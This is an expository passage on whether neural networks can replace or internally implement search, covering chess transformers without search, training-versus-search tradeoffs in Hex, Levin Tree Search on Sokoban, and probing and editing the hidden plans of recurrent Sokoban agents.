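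Their largest network is a transformer (the design behind language models) with 270 million parameters. It takes a position and a move as input and predicts which of 128 ranges contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value. It never generates the next position, so it searches less than the value networks in the table above, but it still needs about 30 evaluations per turn.

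Playing without search, the chess network trained by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2,895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which they describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of its test puzzles. Memorised positions cannot explain the puzzle result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

The same network rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. Stockfish, limited to the 50 milliseconds per move used for the training data, rated 2,713 against programs, so the network did not fully reproduce its teacher's strength. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network rated lower against programs than against humans. Humans often resign lost positions that a program would play on, humans and programs rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical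 blunders more reliably. Strong players who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs each came from a single blunder.

Some of the network's weaknesses come from its input and what it was trained to predict. The input leaves out earlier moves, so the network cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. In completely won positions, many moves fall into the top range of predicted winning chances. The predictions then don't favor a quick win over a slow one, and the network may switch between winning plans without carrying any out.

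Ruoss and colleagues used search to fix the second problem. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, they checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, played the one it preferred. The 2,895 rating therefore includes some help from a search program in finishing won games.

The smallest network, with 9 million parameters, also played Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Its rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. Because the rules for moving pieces are almost unchanged, the drop shows that much of what the network had learned depended on familiar arrangements. A search program that used the rules would at least have correctly predicted the position after each move.

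The form of the training target matters too. Ruoss and colleagues trained three networks on the same number of examples. The one that learned only Stockfish's best move was about 250 points weaker than the two that learned its evaluations. The researchers suspect that training on the full distribution over moves would largely close this gap. AlphaZero's visit counts provide such a distribution. A target of 1/7 for A and 6/7 for B contains information about A that "play B" would leave out.

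Later networks play better without search than earlier ones did. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer that represents each square separately and, when trained for playing strength, learns from the search results of Leela's own games. Using it in Leela's search added more than 100 points to the program's strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call the released version the strongest network that plays without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network using one pass per move won all five games against a human rated above 2,100.

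Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks. The evidence from play against humans comes from fast online games and that five-game match, and nobody has tested such a network at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Programs with search remain well ahead of the best humans. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026, but these come from a list of computer programs and cannot be compared directly with Lichess ratings.

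Miłosz and colleagues also argue that imitating search prepares a network poorly to play without it. Visit counts only roughly indicate which move is most likely to win when no search will follow. The training games also used search, while a network on its own makes weaker moves and reaches positions that those games rarely contain. They therefore trained the network for about two thousand more steps on games it played against itself without search, and rewarded it for winning.

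Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice. The extra training recovered some of these near misses, but it recovered no solutions that the network had given a probability below about 0.05. A search would have had a good chance of checking a second choice, which helps explain why even a small search improves a strong network so much.

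A version trained on puzzles alone improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 points of playing strength. Puzzle scores are therefore a weak guide to strength in full games. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, too, the 270-million-parameter network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search (95.4% against 95.6%), but its tournament rating was 171 points lower.

### Trading training for search

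In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much additional training compensates for a given reduction in search in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies at many points during training. Jones then tested selected copies on the 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

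Using ten times as much computation for training cut the search computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. This held down to a search tree with a single position, where the network is effectively playing without search. A hundredfold increase in training computation would therefore cut the search needed by a factor of about 225.

Whether extra training or more search uses less total compute depends on how many moves the system will play. Suppose training takes T units of compute and searching for one move takes S. Multiplying training by ten adds 9T and saves 14/15 of S on every move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 × T/S moves. If the original training took as much compute as a million searched moves, that point comes after 9.6 million moves. A program that plays a few important games should therefore search, while one that answers millions of people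 could save compute by training longer.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network over every position that might come up. The gain from training applies to all later moves, but the compute has to be spent first.

The evidence for this exchange rate is narrow. Hex on a 9×9 board is small enough for the best of these agents to play perfectly after less than three hours of training on one graphics card. On a harder game, a network might stop improving long before it could replace a large search. All the networks learned from searches of 64 positions per move, so Jones's result concerns search during play and does not show that training could do without search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also grows predictably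 with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but the exchange rate between training and search comes from Jones's work on Hex.

### Hard Sokoban levels

Sokoban allows a comparison between tree search and a network trained without it. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1), which has nine recurrent layers that run once per step, from reward alone on the medium Boxoban levels. It solved 80% of the 3,332 hard levels in less than 48 minutes, or about 0.9 seconds per level. Levin Tree Search, guided by the much smaller DRC(1,1), solved 94% but took 10 hours, or about 10.8 seconds per level.

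*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduced Levin Tree Search for puzzles with one player. The program uses the exact rules and keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. As *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate* (2023) explains, it always explores next the position with the lowest value of

d(n) / p(n)

where d(n) is the number of moves from the start and p(n) is the probability that the policy network would make exactly those moves. The program therefore tries short, likely sequences first. Unlike AlphaZero's search, it needs no value network and continues until it finds a complete solution or runs out of time.

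This order limits how long the search can take. If the solution has a score of C, every position explored before it has a score of at most C, so its depth is at most C × p(n). The probabilities of the separate branches add up to no more than 1, so their depths add up to no more than C, and the program explores at most about C positions before it finds the solution. For a 40-step solution, the limit is about 2,700 positions if the policy gives each move a probability of 0.9, and about 300,000 if it gives each move 0.8. A policy network that usually fails to solve a level on its own can therefore still guide a search to the answer, provided it never gives a necessary move a very low probability.

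The hard levels were selected based on another DRC's failures, which put the DRC(9,1) at a disadvantage. The search also had the exact rules and made no real moves until it had a solution, so it could abandon a line after jamming a box, while the DRC(9,1) could not take back a push. But the search relied on a much weaker network. With a better one, it might have needed far fewer positions, though each would have taken more computation to evaluate. Guez and colleagues report only one time and one score for each method, so their comparison does not show which would do better given equal time.

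Later searches removed much of the difference in speed. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) replaced the neural network with a simpler predictor that needs far less computation. The resulting search solved all the hard levels in an average of 3.3 seconds each. A second version explored about 12,000 positions per level and took 0.76 seconds, slightly less than the DRC(9,1) had needed in 2019. These times come from different machines, and the paper lists 3.6 seconds per level for Guez and colleagues' search, which is only a third of the average calculated from their 10 hours.

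## What extra thinking steps do for a recurrent Sokoban agent

A tree search uses extra time to explore more positions. A policy network without memory gains nothing from extra time, because it repeats the same calculation as long as the board is unchanged. The DRC has no search program, but its internal state keeps changing even when the board doesn't. If the network computes a route through those changes, it should play better when given extra steps before it moves.

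### A memory with the shape of the board

The DRC consists of ConvLSTM layers. An ordinary LSTM, an older kind of recurrent layer, keeps its memory as one flat list of numbers. A ConvLSTM keeps a grid with the same layout as the board, and in the agents of Guez and colleagues each square of the grid holds 32 numbers. At every update the layer computes, for each of these numbers,

new memory = keep × old memory + write × candidate

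where "keep" and "write" lie between 0 and 1 and the candidate is the new information. All three depend on the square and its eight neighbours, and the layer uses the same weights everywhere. What the network learns about a box beside a wall in one part of the board therefore applies wherever the same arrangement turns up.

A DRC(D,N) stacks D layers and runs the whole stack N times per environment step. Let i_t be the encoded picture of the board at step t, s the memory of all the layers together, and f one pass through the stack. The memory after the step is

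s_t = f(f(… f(s_{t−1}, i_t) …, i_t), i_t)

with f applied N times. Each layer has its own weights, but every tick uses the same ones, so the second tick repeats the first tick's calculation on the memory that the first tick left behind. After the last tick, a small ordinary network turns the top layer's output and the encoded board into action probabilities and a value.

Each layer can pass information only one square further. The nine layers that a DRC(3,3) runs before each action are just enough to carry a signal across the 8 by 8 floor. Guez and colleagues added a faster route called pooling, which takes the average and the maximum of each of the 32 numbers over the whole board and passes a summary to every square at the next tick. The summary could indicate that some box is still off target, but not where the box is. Without pooling, the network learned more slowly at first but reached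 the same final performance.

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with an actor-critic algorithm, with the policy output as the actor and the value output as the critic. The estimated return combines rewards from a recorded stretch of play with the critic's prediction of later rewards. Training also backpropagates gradients through 20 steps of memory, so it can strengthen a calculation that helps only several moves later. The discount γ is 0.97, so the 10 points for finishing a level are worth only about 3 when the finish is 40 steps away.

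### Results after a billion steps

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and several other networks on the unfiltered Boxoban levels and tested them on levels they had not seen.

| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, memory laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network without memory | 14% | 96% |
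| CNN | Plainer convolutional network without memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Imagines 15 steps with a learned world model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, flat memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a small search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers that copy a classic planning algorithm, value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The three networks designed with planning machinery all did worse than the plain CNN, but such machinery can help on other problems. VIN suits problems in which an agent walks to a goal past fixed obstacles. On a 32 by 32 maze of that kind, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps, while the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps the DRC had a slight lead, 99% to 97%. VIN's structure fits Sokoban badly because the obstacles move.

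The I2A score also depends on the setup. Its designers originally reported 90%, using an unlimited supply of new levels and a world model trained in advance. Guez and colleagues used a fixed set of levels and trained the world model together with the agent.

The flat LSTM has memory and repeats its layers as often as the DRC, so recurrence alone does not explain the DRC's lead. The layout of the memory matters a lot. Repeating the layers matters less than having enough of them. On the medium levels, a DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each, overtook the DRC(3,3) and solved 94% of levels, compared with 91.5%.

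The DRC also learned from comparatively few examples. When the DRC(3,3) was trained on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The difference for the DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points.

### Is the DRC better than MuZero?

Later papers make stronger claims for the DRC. In their work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as a rival to MuZero, and Bush and colleagues write that it outperforms MuZero in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues cite an experiment from *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024), which tested how well an observer can predict what different agents will do. All the agents trained for 25 million steps, and MuZero used a world model that predicts the whole board and was designed for another system, Thinker.

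A Sokoban agent is still learning fast at 25 million steps. Guez and colleagues' DRC solved 80% of levels after 20 million steps and needed far longer to reach 99%, so a comparison at this stage mostly measures how fast agents learn. Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero, tuned for Sokoban, solved 97% of levels using 25 simulations per move. That figure is an average over the last tenth of training, whereas the DRC's 99% comes from separate test levels.

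DRC results also vary between implementations. Taufeeque and colleagues note that another group's version learned considerably more slowly than the original and levelled off at a lower performance. The two systems perform similarly on easy levels, and these figures don't show which would be stronger with equal training and computation.

### Making the agent wait

Guez and colleagues tested whether the DRC can use extra time by running five networks, all trained on the unfiltered levels, on the same 5,000 medium levels. At the start of a level they forced up to ten thinking steps, replacing the agent's action with one that does nothing. The network received the same picture at each of these steps and kept updating its memory. Success rose by about 5%.

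A flat LSTM given the same idle steps did not improve, so waiting does not help every network with a memory. The result is weaker evidence that the DRC does something special with the time, because the flat LSTM played much worse and may have had no useful calculation to continue.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with a DRC(3,3) that they had trained for two billion steps. Six thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and by 16 steps the gain was slightly smaller. With six thinking steps, the network completes 21 ticks before its first real move instead of three. Their breakdown of the levels at six thinking steps shows what lies behind the average:

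| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.9% |
| Newly failed | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, higher return | 19.0% |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.2% |
| Solved both times, lower return | 5.3% |
| Failed both times | 16.5% |

Without thinking steps, the agent failed 23.4% of these levels. Adding them reduced its failures by about a fifth overall. The agent also failed some levels that it had solved without the extra steps, but new solutions outnumbered new failures three to one. There would be no reason to expect this ratio if the extra steps only disturbed the network at random.

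Taufeeque and colleagues compared success with eight thinking steps and with none throughout training. Most of the benefit from thinking steps arose in the first 70 million steps of training. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. They suggest that medium levels become easier for the network and that it also learns to take the time it needs without being forced.

The rewards give the agent little reason to wait on every level. In the replication, a solved level earns roughly 20 points more than a failed one, counting the 0.1 penalty for each step up to the time limit. By the end of training, the agent failed only 0.7% of unfiltered test levels. Preventing all of those failures would add an average of about 0.14 points per level, while six idle steps would subtract 0.6. Waiting therefore raises the average reward only if the agent can do it mainly on the levels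 where it helps.

### The first box comes too early

*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed with none. In the failed attempts, the agent pushed the first box onto a target four steps earlier, on average, than in the successful ones. It also placed the second and third boxes earlier, but the fourth later.

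In one example, three boxes matter, A, B and C. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes C one square to the right. It then pushes A towards a target, which cuts B off from its own target. After six thinking steps, the agent moves A first, which leaves room for B, and solves the level.

The training rewards encourage this haste because the bonus for finishing comes late and is heavily discounted. On most levels the nearest box can safely be pushed first, so a network that has not yet computed whether the current level is an exception will usually do well by pushing that box anyway.

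Forced waiting could help simply by preventing a ruinous move in the first few steps, before the network has settled on a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gain. But even without thinking steps, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. In many of the failed levels, therefore, the mistake came after the period the idle steps covered, so the extra computation must have changed the agent's later moves.

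These comparisons use levels chosen because the outcome changed, so they explain how the agent had failed the levels it solved with extra thinking steps, but they do not show that haste causes most of its failures. The agent still fails 18.7% of medium levels after six thinking steps, possibly for a different reason.

Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, but A*, a standard search algorithm, did not reliably explore more positions on them. This is some evidence that the network does not go through positions the way A* does. But the A* program evaluated positions only by the distance from each box to its nearest target, so a better-informed search might also have difficulty with different levels than this A* did.

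### Walking in circles

Sometimes the agent takes extra time unprompted. It walks in a loop back to where it started without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step of the loop lowers its score by 0.1 points and leaves the puzzle unchanged. After merging overlapping loops, they counted 13,702 in the agent's play on the medium validation levels.

Most of the cycles began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Making the agent think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles.

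In a second test, when the agent was about to start a cycle of N steps, Taufeeque and colleagues made it stand still for N steps instead. In 82% of cases, it then went at least N steps without starting another cycle. In at least 60% of cases, it also followed the same path as it had after the real cycle for the next 30 steps, the median solution length in the training set. So for most cycles, walking the cycle made no difference to what the agent did next.

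The researchers also measured the state of the agent's plan with a probe that uses the network's activations to predict which way each box will later move. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only when the probe finds most of the pushes that follow and predicts few false ones. The F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% when no cycle was starting. It rose by 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.84 at similar times in levels without a cycle. Because the agent touches no box during a cycle, the pushes still to come are the same at the end as at the beginning, so the rise reflects a change in the network.

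The faster improvement is hard to interpret because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%, and the levels with cycles may be harder. The measurements do show that the agent paces when its plan is poor and that the plan improves during the pacing.

### Does the agent pace in order to think?

All of this would also be true of an agent that paces by accident. Suppose its plan keeps switching between routes, so the agent sets off, turns back and sets off again. Its memory updates on every step, and eventually the plan settles on one route. The plan would also settle if the agent stood still for the same number of steps, and the loop would disappear.

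Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a single box beside its target and two paths for the agent. The agent takes three steps to the right, walks back to the start and goes left. Both paths are equally good, so the detour cannot improve the solution.

They argue that the DRC's loops are not accidental because the ResNet almost never goes in circles. If training could remove loops from the ResNet, it could also have removed them from the DRC had they done much harm. But the ResNet has no memory, so when it returns to the same board it will tend to make the same choice again and stay in the loop until time runs out. A loop can therefore make the ResNet fail the whole level, whereas a four-step loop lowers the DRC's score by only 0.4 points. Since training put far more pressure on the ResNet to avoid loops, their rarity there is weak evidence about the DRC.

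A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in the middle of a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The network therefore seems to have no clear internal signal that the agent is in a cycle. It could still have learned to delay whenever no route is strong enough, without representing the delay itself.

Some cycles are probably accidental, since about a quarter of the DRC(3,3)'s early cycles remained after six thinking steps. The DRC(1,1) also paces and benefits from extra time, but a smaller share of its early cycles disappeared, at just over 60%. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the weaker network goes in circles by accident more often.

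### Other reasons why time might help

The choice of levels makes the benefit of thinking steps look larger than it usually is. Guez and colleagues filtered the medium set in a way that favours agents that carry work over from one step to the next, and thinking steps give the DRC more chance to do that. On the unfiltered levels the agent already solves 99%, so extra time could add at most about one percentage point. The filtering cannot have produced the whole effect, because the flat LSTM gained nothing on the same levels, but the 5% gain applies to this set of puzzles and not to Sokoban in general.

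Taufeeque and colleagues compared saved copies of the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet that did equally well on easy levels. The two also did about equally well on medium and hard levels, so success on harder levels is not a sign of special planning ability.

Another possibility is that waiting only gives information more time to cross the board. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that pooling already spreads information everywhere, and that the ResNet plays worse despite having a larger receptive field in a single pass. They call this evidence weak. The pooling point is especially weak, because pooling discards the positions of objects and the network learns to play as well without it. A better argument is based on the number of layers. A DRC(3,3) can carry a signal across the floor before its first action, so one crossing cannot explain why the agent continues to gain from several more steps. A signal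 that follows a winding route around walls would need longer, but a network that traces routes this way already does part of what planning requires.

Extra ticks also act like extra layers, and a deeper network might recognise dangerous arrangements better without representing any route. To test whether the benefit of thinking steps is linked to plans, Bush and colleagues saved a separately trained DRC(3,3) every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without, and measured how accurately probes could read its future moves. The benefit and the probes' accuracy rose together, and the benefit became reliable only once the probes could read the plan fairly well. Both might have risen because the network was improving at everything, so the correlation is not enough to conclude that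 the agent uses the plan. Testing that requires changing the plan inside the network and observing what the agent does.

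## Reading and changing the plan in the agent's hidden state

Each layer of the DRC stores 32 unlabeled numbers for every square of the board. To change the plan, researchers first have to work out which patterns in these numbers represent it. Bush and colleagues did this with linear probes.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes a list of activations g and computes a score for each possible answer k:

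l_k = w_k · g

The weights w_k belong to the probe, which predicts the answer with the highest score. To fit them, a researcher runs the agent on many levels, saves the activations together with the correct answers, and adjusts the weights until the predictions match those answers as closely as possible. The network itself does not change. A probe that chooses between five answers from the 32 numbers at one square has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level. If such a probe predicts the agent's moves well, the network must already have computed most of what the prediction requires.

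A probe can read information that no later layer of the network uses, such as information left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear case in a transformer that counts the objects in an image. In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the activations for the parts of the image that show objects, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same places, yet replacing the activations changed the answer.

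A probe's accuracy can overstate or understate how much a network uses the information the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier research that deleted this information and measured how much worse the network did at its task. The drop in performance did not reliably match the probe's accuracy.

### Two facts about every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network whose memory has the shape of the board would store its plan square by square. They defined two facts about each square:

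- The agent approach direction is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square.
- The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that the event will not happen again before the episode ends.

Suppose the agent stands just to the left of a box, and the target is two squares to the right of the box. If the agent pushes the box straight there, the box push direction is "right" for the box's starting square and the next square, and "never" for the target. The agent approach direction is also "right" for the first two squares, because the agent moves right into each one as it pushes the box out. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers can fill them in only after the episode.

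The labels for the whole board form a map of the routes ahead. The map leaves out the order of the moves, and if two boxes will leave the same square at different times, it shows only the first push. But the network seems to store its plan in roughly this form. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These probes had 10,240 weights and did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the network probably does not store an ordered list of moves.

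### How accurately the probes read the plan

The agent was a DRC(3,3) that solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels after 250 million training steps. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of its play and tested them on 1,000 others, using the activations after the last tick of each step. The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without predicting any moves. They therefore averaged the F1 scores of the five classes, which gives each class equal weight.

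They trained probes of the same kind on the raw board for comparison. Averaging their scores for the separate classes gives these results for the network's final layer:

| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Network, one square | 85% | 87% |
| Network, 3 × 3 squares | 90% | 94% |
| Raw board, one square | 23% | 25% |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 46% | 52% |

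A one-square probe on the raw board receives only what is on that square, such as a wall, a box or an empty target. It therefore makes the same prediction for every square of a given kind, and it nearly always predicts "never". The network's activations at the same square also contain information from elsewhere on the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improves the raw-board probes by about 25 points but the network's probes by only about 5, so the network stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

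Linear probes do better on the hidden state than on the raw board, but this is weak evidence of planning. A linear probe cannot combine facts about several squares to check whether a path is clear, so the comparison shows only that the network has processed the board. The plans also contain mistakes. Bush and colleagues found more of them in the agent's own route than in the boxes' routes, mostly where the agent walks without pushing a box.

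The probes' readings become more accurate while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues made the agent take five thinking steps without acting at the start of 1,000 episodes, and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. F1 scores rose for both concepts in all three layers. Some of the rise over the first few ticks may have occurred because the probes were trained only on activations from the end of a step.

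The F1 score measures how well the plan matches what the agent later does, so an agent that stuck to a hopeless route would also score well. The rise in the score shows that the plan gets closer to the agent's eventual behaviour. The evidence that the plan also gets better is that the agent solves more levels after waiting.

### Sending the agent the long way round

The weights for each class form a list of 32 numbers, the same length as the activations at one square. Adding them to the activations,

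g′ = g + w_k

raises the probe's score for class k. If the network uses the same pattern as the probe, the agent should then behave as though class k were part of its plan.

Bush and colleagues tried this in levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set of levels, the agent can walk to the area with the boxes by either route. In the other, three boxes are already next to targets and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. They designed 25 levels of each type and expanded each set to 200 by reflecting and rotating the levels.

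To edit the agent's hidden state, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector to one square at the start of the long route until the agent made that move. A trial succeeded only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the trials with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent routes, probe vectors | Agent routes, random vectors | Box routes, probe vectors | Box routes, random vectors |
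|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Final | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in some cases. In a level with only two routes, anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent down the other. But results varied widely between vectors, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for agent routes in the final layer.

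The same could be true of the probe vectors, since marking the short route "never" blocks it. When Bush and colleagues left out that marking and set only the direction, success fell much further for agent routes than for box routes. The evidence that an edit writes a new route, instead of just blocking the old one, is therefore stronger for boxes. In the examples they show, the probes read a plan for the long route after four steps, although the edit had set a direction on only one of its squares.

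Their third experiment is harder to explain as blocking or damage. It used 200 levels with the corridor trap, in which pushing the nearest box onto its target seals off the rest of the level. Without thinking steps the agent failed all 200, and with them it solved the vast majority. Bush and colleagues then allowed no thinking steps and edited the target square at the mouth of the corridor by adding the vector for the agent walking in. When made in the second layer, this edit often led the agent to solve the level, which damage to the network would be unlikely to do. The edit concerned where the agent would walk but changed where it pushed a box, so the network must use one part of the plan to work out another.

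Setting the box's direction instead worked no better than using random vectors in the second layer, but in the final layer it worked much better than setting the agent's direction. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network detects conflicts between routes in or just after the second layer, then updates the boxes' routes.

### When the plan appears in training

Bush and colleagues found that plans became readable in all three layers early in training, at the same time as the agent began to benefit from thinking steps. They trained new probes for every saved copy of the network because the correct labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which changes as it learns.

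They also measured how much each copy's F1 scores rose between the first and fifteenth ticks of waiting. Copies that could improve their plans during the wait also solved more extra levels when given that time. This links the benefit of waiting to changes in the plan during the wait, which is more direct than linking it to the probes' overall accuracy. It is still a correlation, and an agent whose play becomes more consistent during training also becomes easier for a probe to predict.

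### Stricter tests on hard levels

It is easy to redirect an agent in a handmade level with two open routes. Taufeeque and colleagues instead tested their own DRC(3,3) on the hard Boxoban levels. Each of their probes read all three layers at one square, and they left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, in episodes that last at most 120 steps.

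They also changed the formula for the edit. If p is the list of the probe's weights for the chosen direction, h the activations and α the score they want to reach, the new activations are

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h)

This is the smallest change that raises the score to α. For example, if the score is 12 and α is 30, the edit adds 18p/‖p‖². Since p·p equals ‖p‖², the new score is 12 + 18 = 30. If the score is already above 30, the formula changes nothing. The edit also sets the scores of the other four classes to zero. The edit succeeds if the agent's behaviour changes in the chosen way.

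| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box directions, the best-case measure counts a success if at least one of the three alternatives to the agent's own choice works without an obvious deadlock. Taufeeque and colleagues added this measure because the agent tended to ignore edits that would ruin the level, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target was elsewhere. These ignored edits lower the average, but they would be expected if later parts of the plan also influence the next move. Edits may also have failed because each one changed only one square and left the old plan in place on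 the others. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually found a better route and followed it.

In Sokoban, the next-box probe is slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe, yet edits based on it rarely change what the agent does. Huang and Chang found the same problem in image counting.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The two groups' percentages measure different things. Bush and colleagues edited several squares repeatedly and counted the levels that ended as they intended. Both routes in those levels led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues tested individual moves at many points in difficult levels, where moving in the direction they chose could be a serious mistake. They report that simply adding the probe's weights, as Bush and colleagues did, was not enough to produce effects on these levels. The networks and the probes also differed in their training.

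| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 200 handmade levels of each type | Hard Boxoban levels |
| Squares edited | Short route and start of long route | Current square of the box or agent |
| What counts as success | Solving the level by the long route | Making the chosen move |
| Agent directions | 98.8% in the final layer | 7.1% on average, 20.7% at best |
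| Box directions | 80.6% in the final layer | 49.3% on average, 82.5% at best |

The largest gap is for the agent's own direction. In the levels where Bush and colleagues changed the agent's path, the agent first had to walk some distance without pushing anything, so no plan for a box could interfere with the edit. On the hard levels, many of the tested moves were pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues later studied path channels, the parts of the hidden state that mark future routes. They explain that the channels for the agent's movement affect its actions only when it is not pushing a box.

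An experiment in their first paper supports this explanation. In a small level with two equally good paths, setting the agent's direction on the first step made it follow the chosen path consistently. When a level had many workable paths, box directions guided the agent more effectively.

The agent-direction probe may also have been a poor tool. It predicts how the agent will leave a square, which Bush and colleagues found somewhat harder to read from a single square than how it will arrive. The later work found that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the moves. Editing the agent-movement channels directly succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The weak result for agent directions therefore reflects the method as well as the network. The result for box directions is good evidence that the agent uses its plan on difficult levels.

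### Other networks and another game

A DRC can form a plan without repeated ticks. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1), which makes one tick per step, for 100 million steps. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels. One-square probes read box directions well only in layers 6 to 8 and agent directions only in layers 8 and 9. Editing box directions worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network changes its box routes in layer 6 and only represents them in later layers. The DRC(9,1) took more environment steps to form a plan than the DRC(3,3) did.

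They also trained a DRC(1,9), which has one layer and runs it nine times. This network was weaker, solving 84.9% of unseen levels and gaining only 0.8% from thinking steps. Probes could still read its plans, and edits could still redirect it, though they changed the agent's own path more reliably than the paths of boxes.

A ResNet has no memory, so it must form any plan in a single pass. In a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers, Bush and colleagues found that the accuracy of one-square probes rose until about block 10 for box directions and block 16 for agent directions. This would fit a network that works out the boxes' routes before its own movements. Edits were very successful in the first block on both types of shortcut level, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. The researchers had to make the vectors four times as large for the edits to work in both the ResNet and the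 DRC(9,1).

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on all the layers of a smaller ResNet and reached an F1 score of 84.5%. This was close to the 86.4% for their DRC(3,3), but on easier levels. The ResNet probe predicted 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The DRC's plans improved as an episode went on, but the ResNet's did not. A network can therefore represent a long plan without recurrence, but recurrence lets it keep improving the plan.

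All these networks use convolutions, which suit a game where each square depends mainly on its neighbours. Mini PacMan has the same grid structure but a different aim, which is to eat food in a maze while ghosts chase the agent. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on the game and at first found little evidence that the network represented the agent approach direction. An episode can run through several levels and the ghosts keep moving, so the agent may have no settled route to the end.

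After trying other concepts, Bush and colleagues found that one-square probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. When the probes also had to predict direction, 3 × 3 probes worked much better. The scores were still relatively low, perhaps because the agent plans as far as the next pill or edible ghost rather than a fixed number of steps. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose the 16-step limit after the original concept had failed and report no edits to the agent's hidden state in this game, so the evidence that the agent uses a plan is much weaker than in Sokoban.

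## How the network builds its plan, and whether that is search

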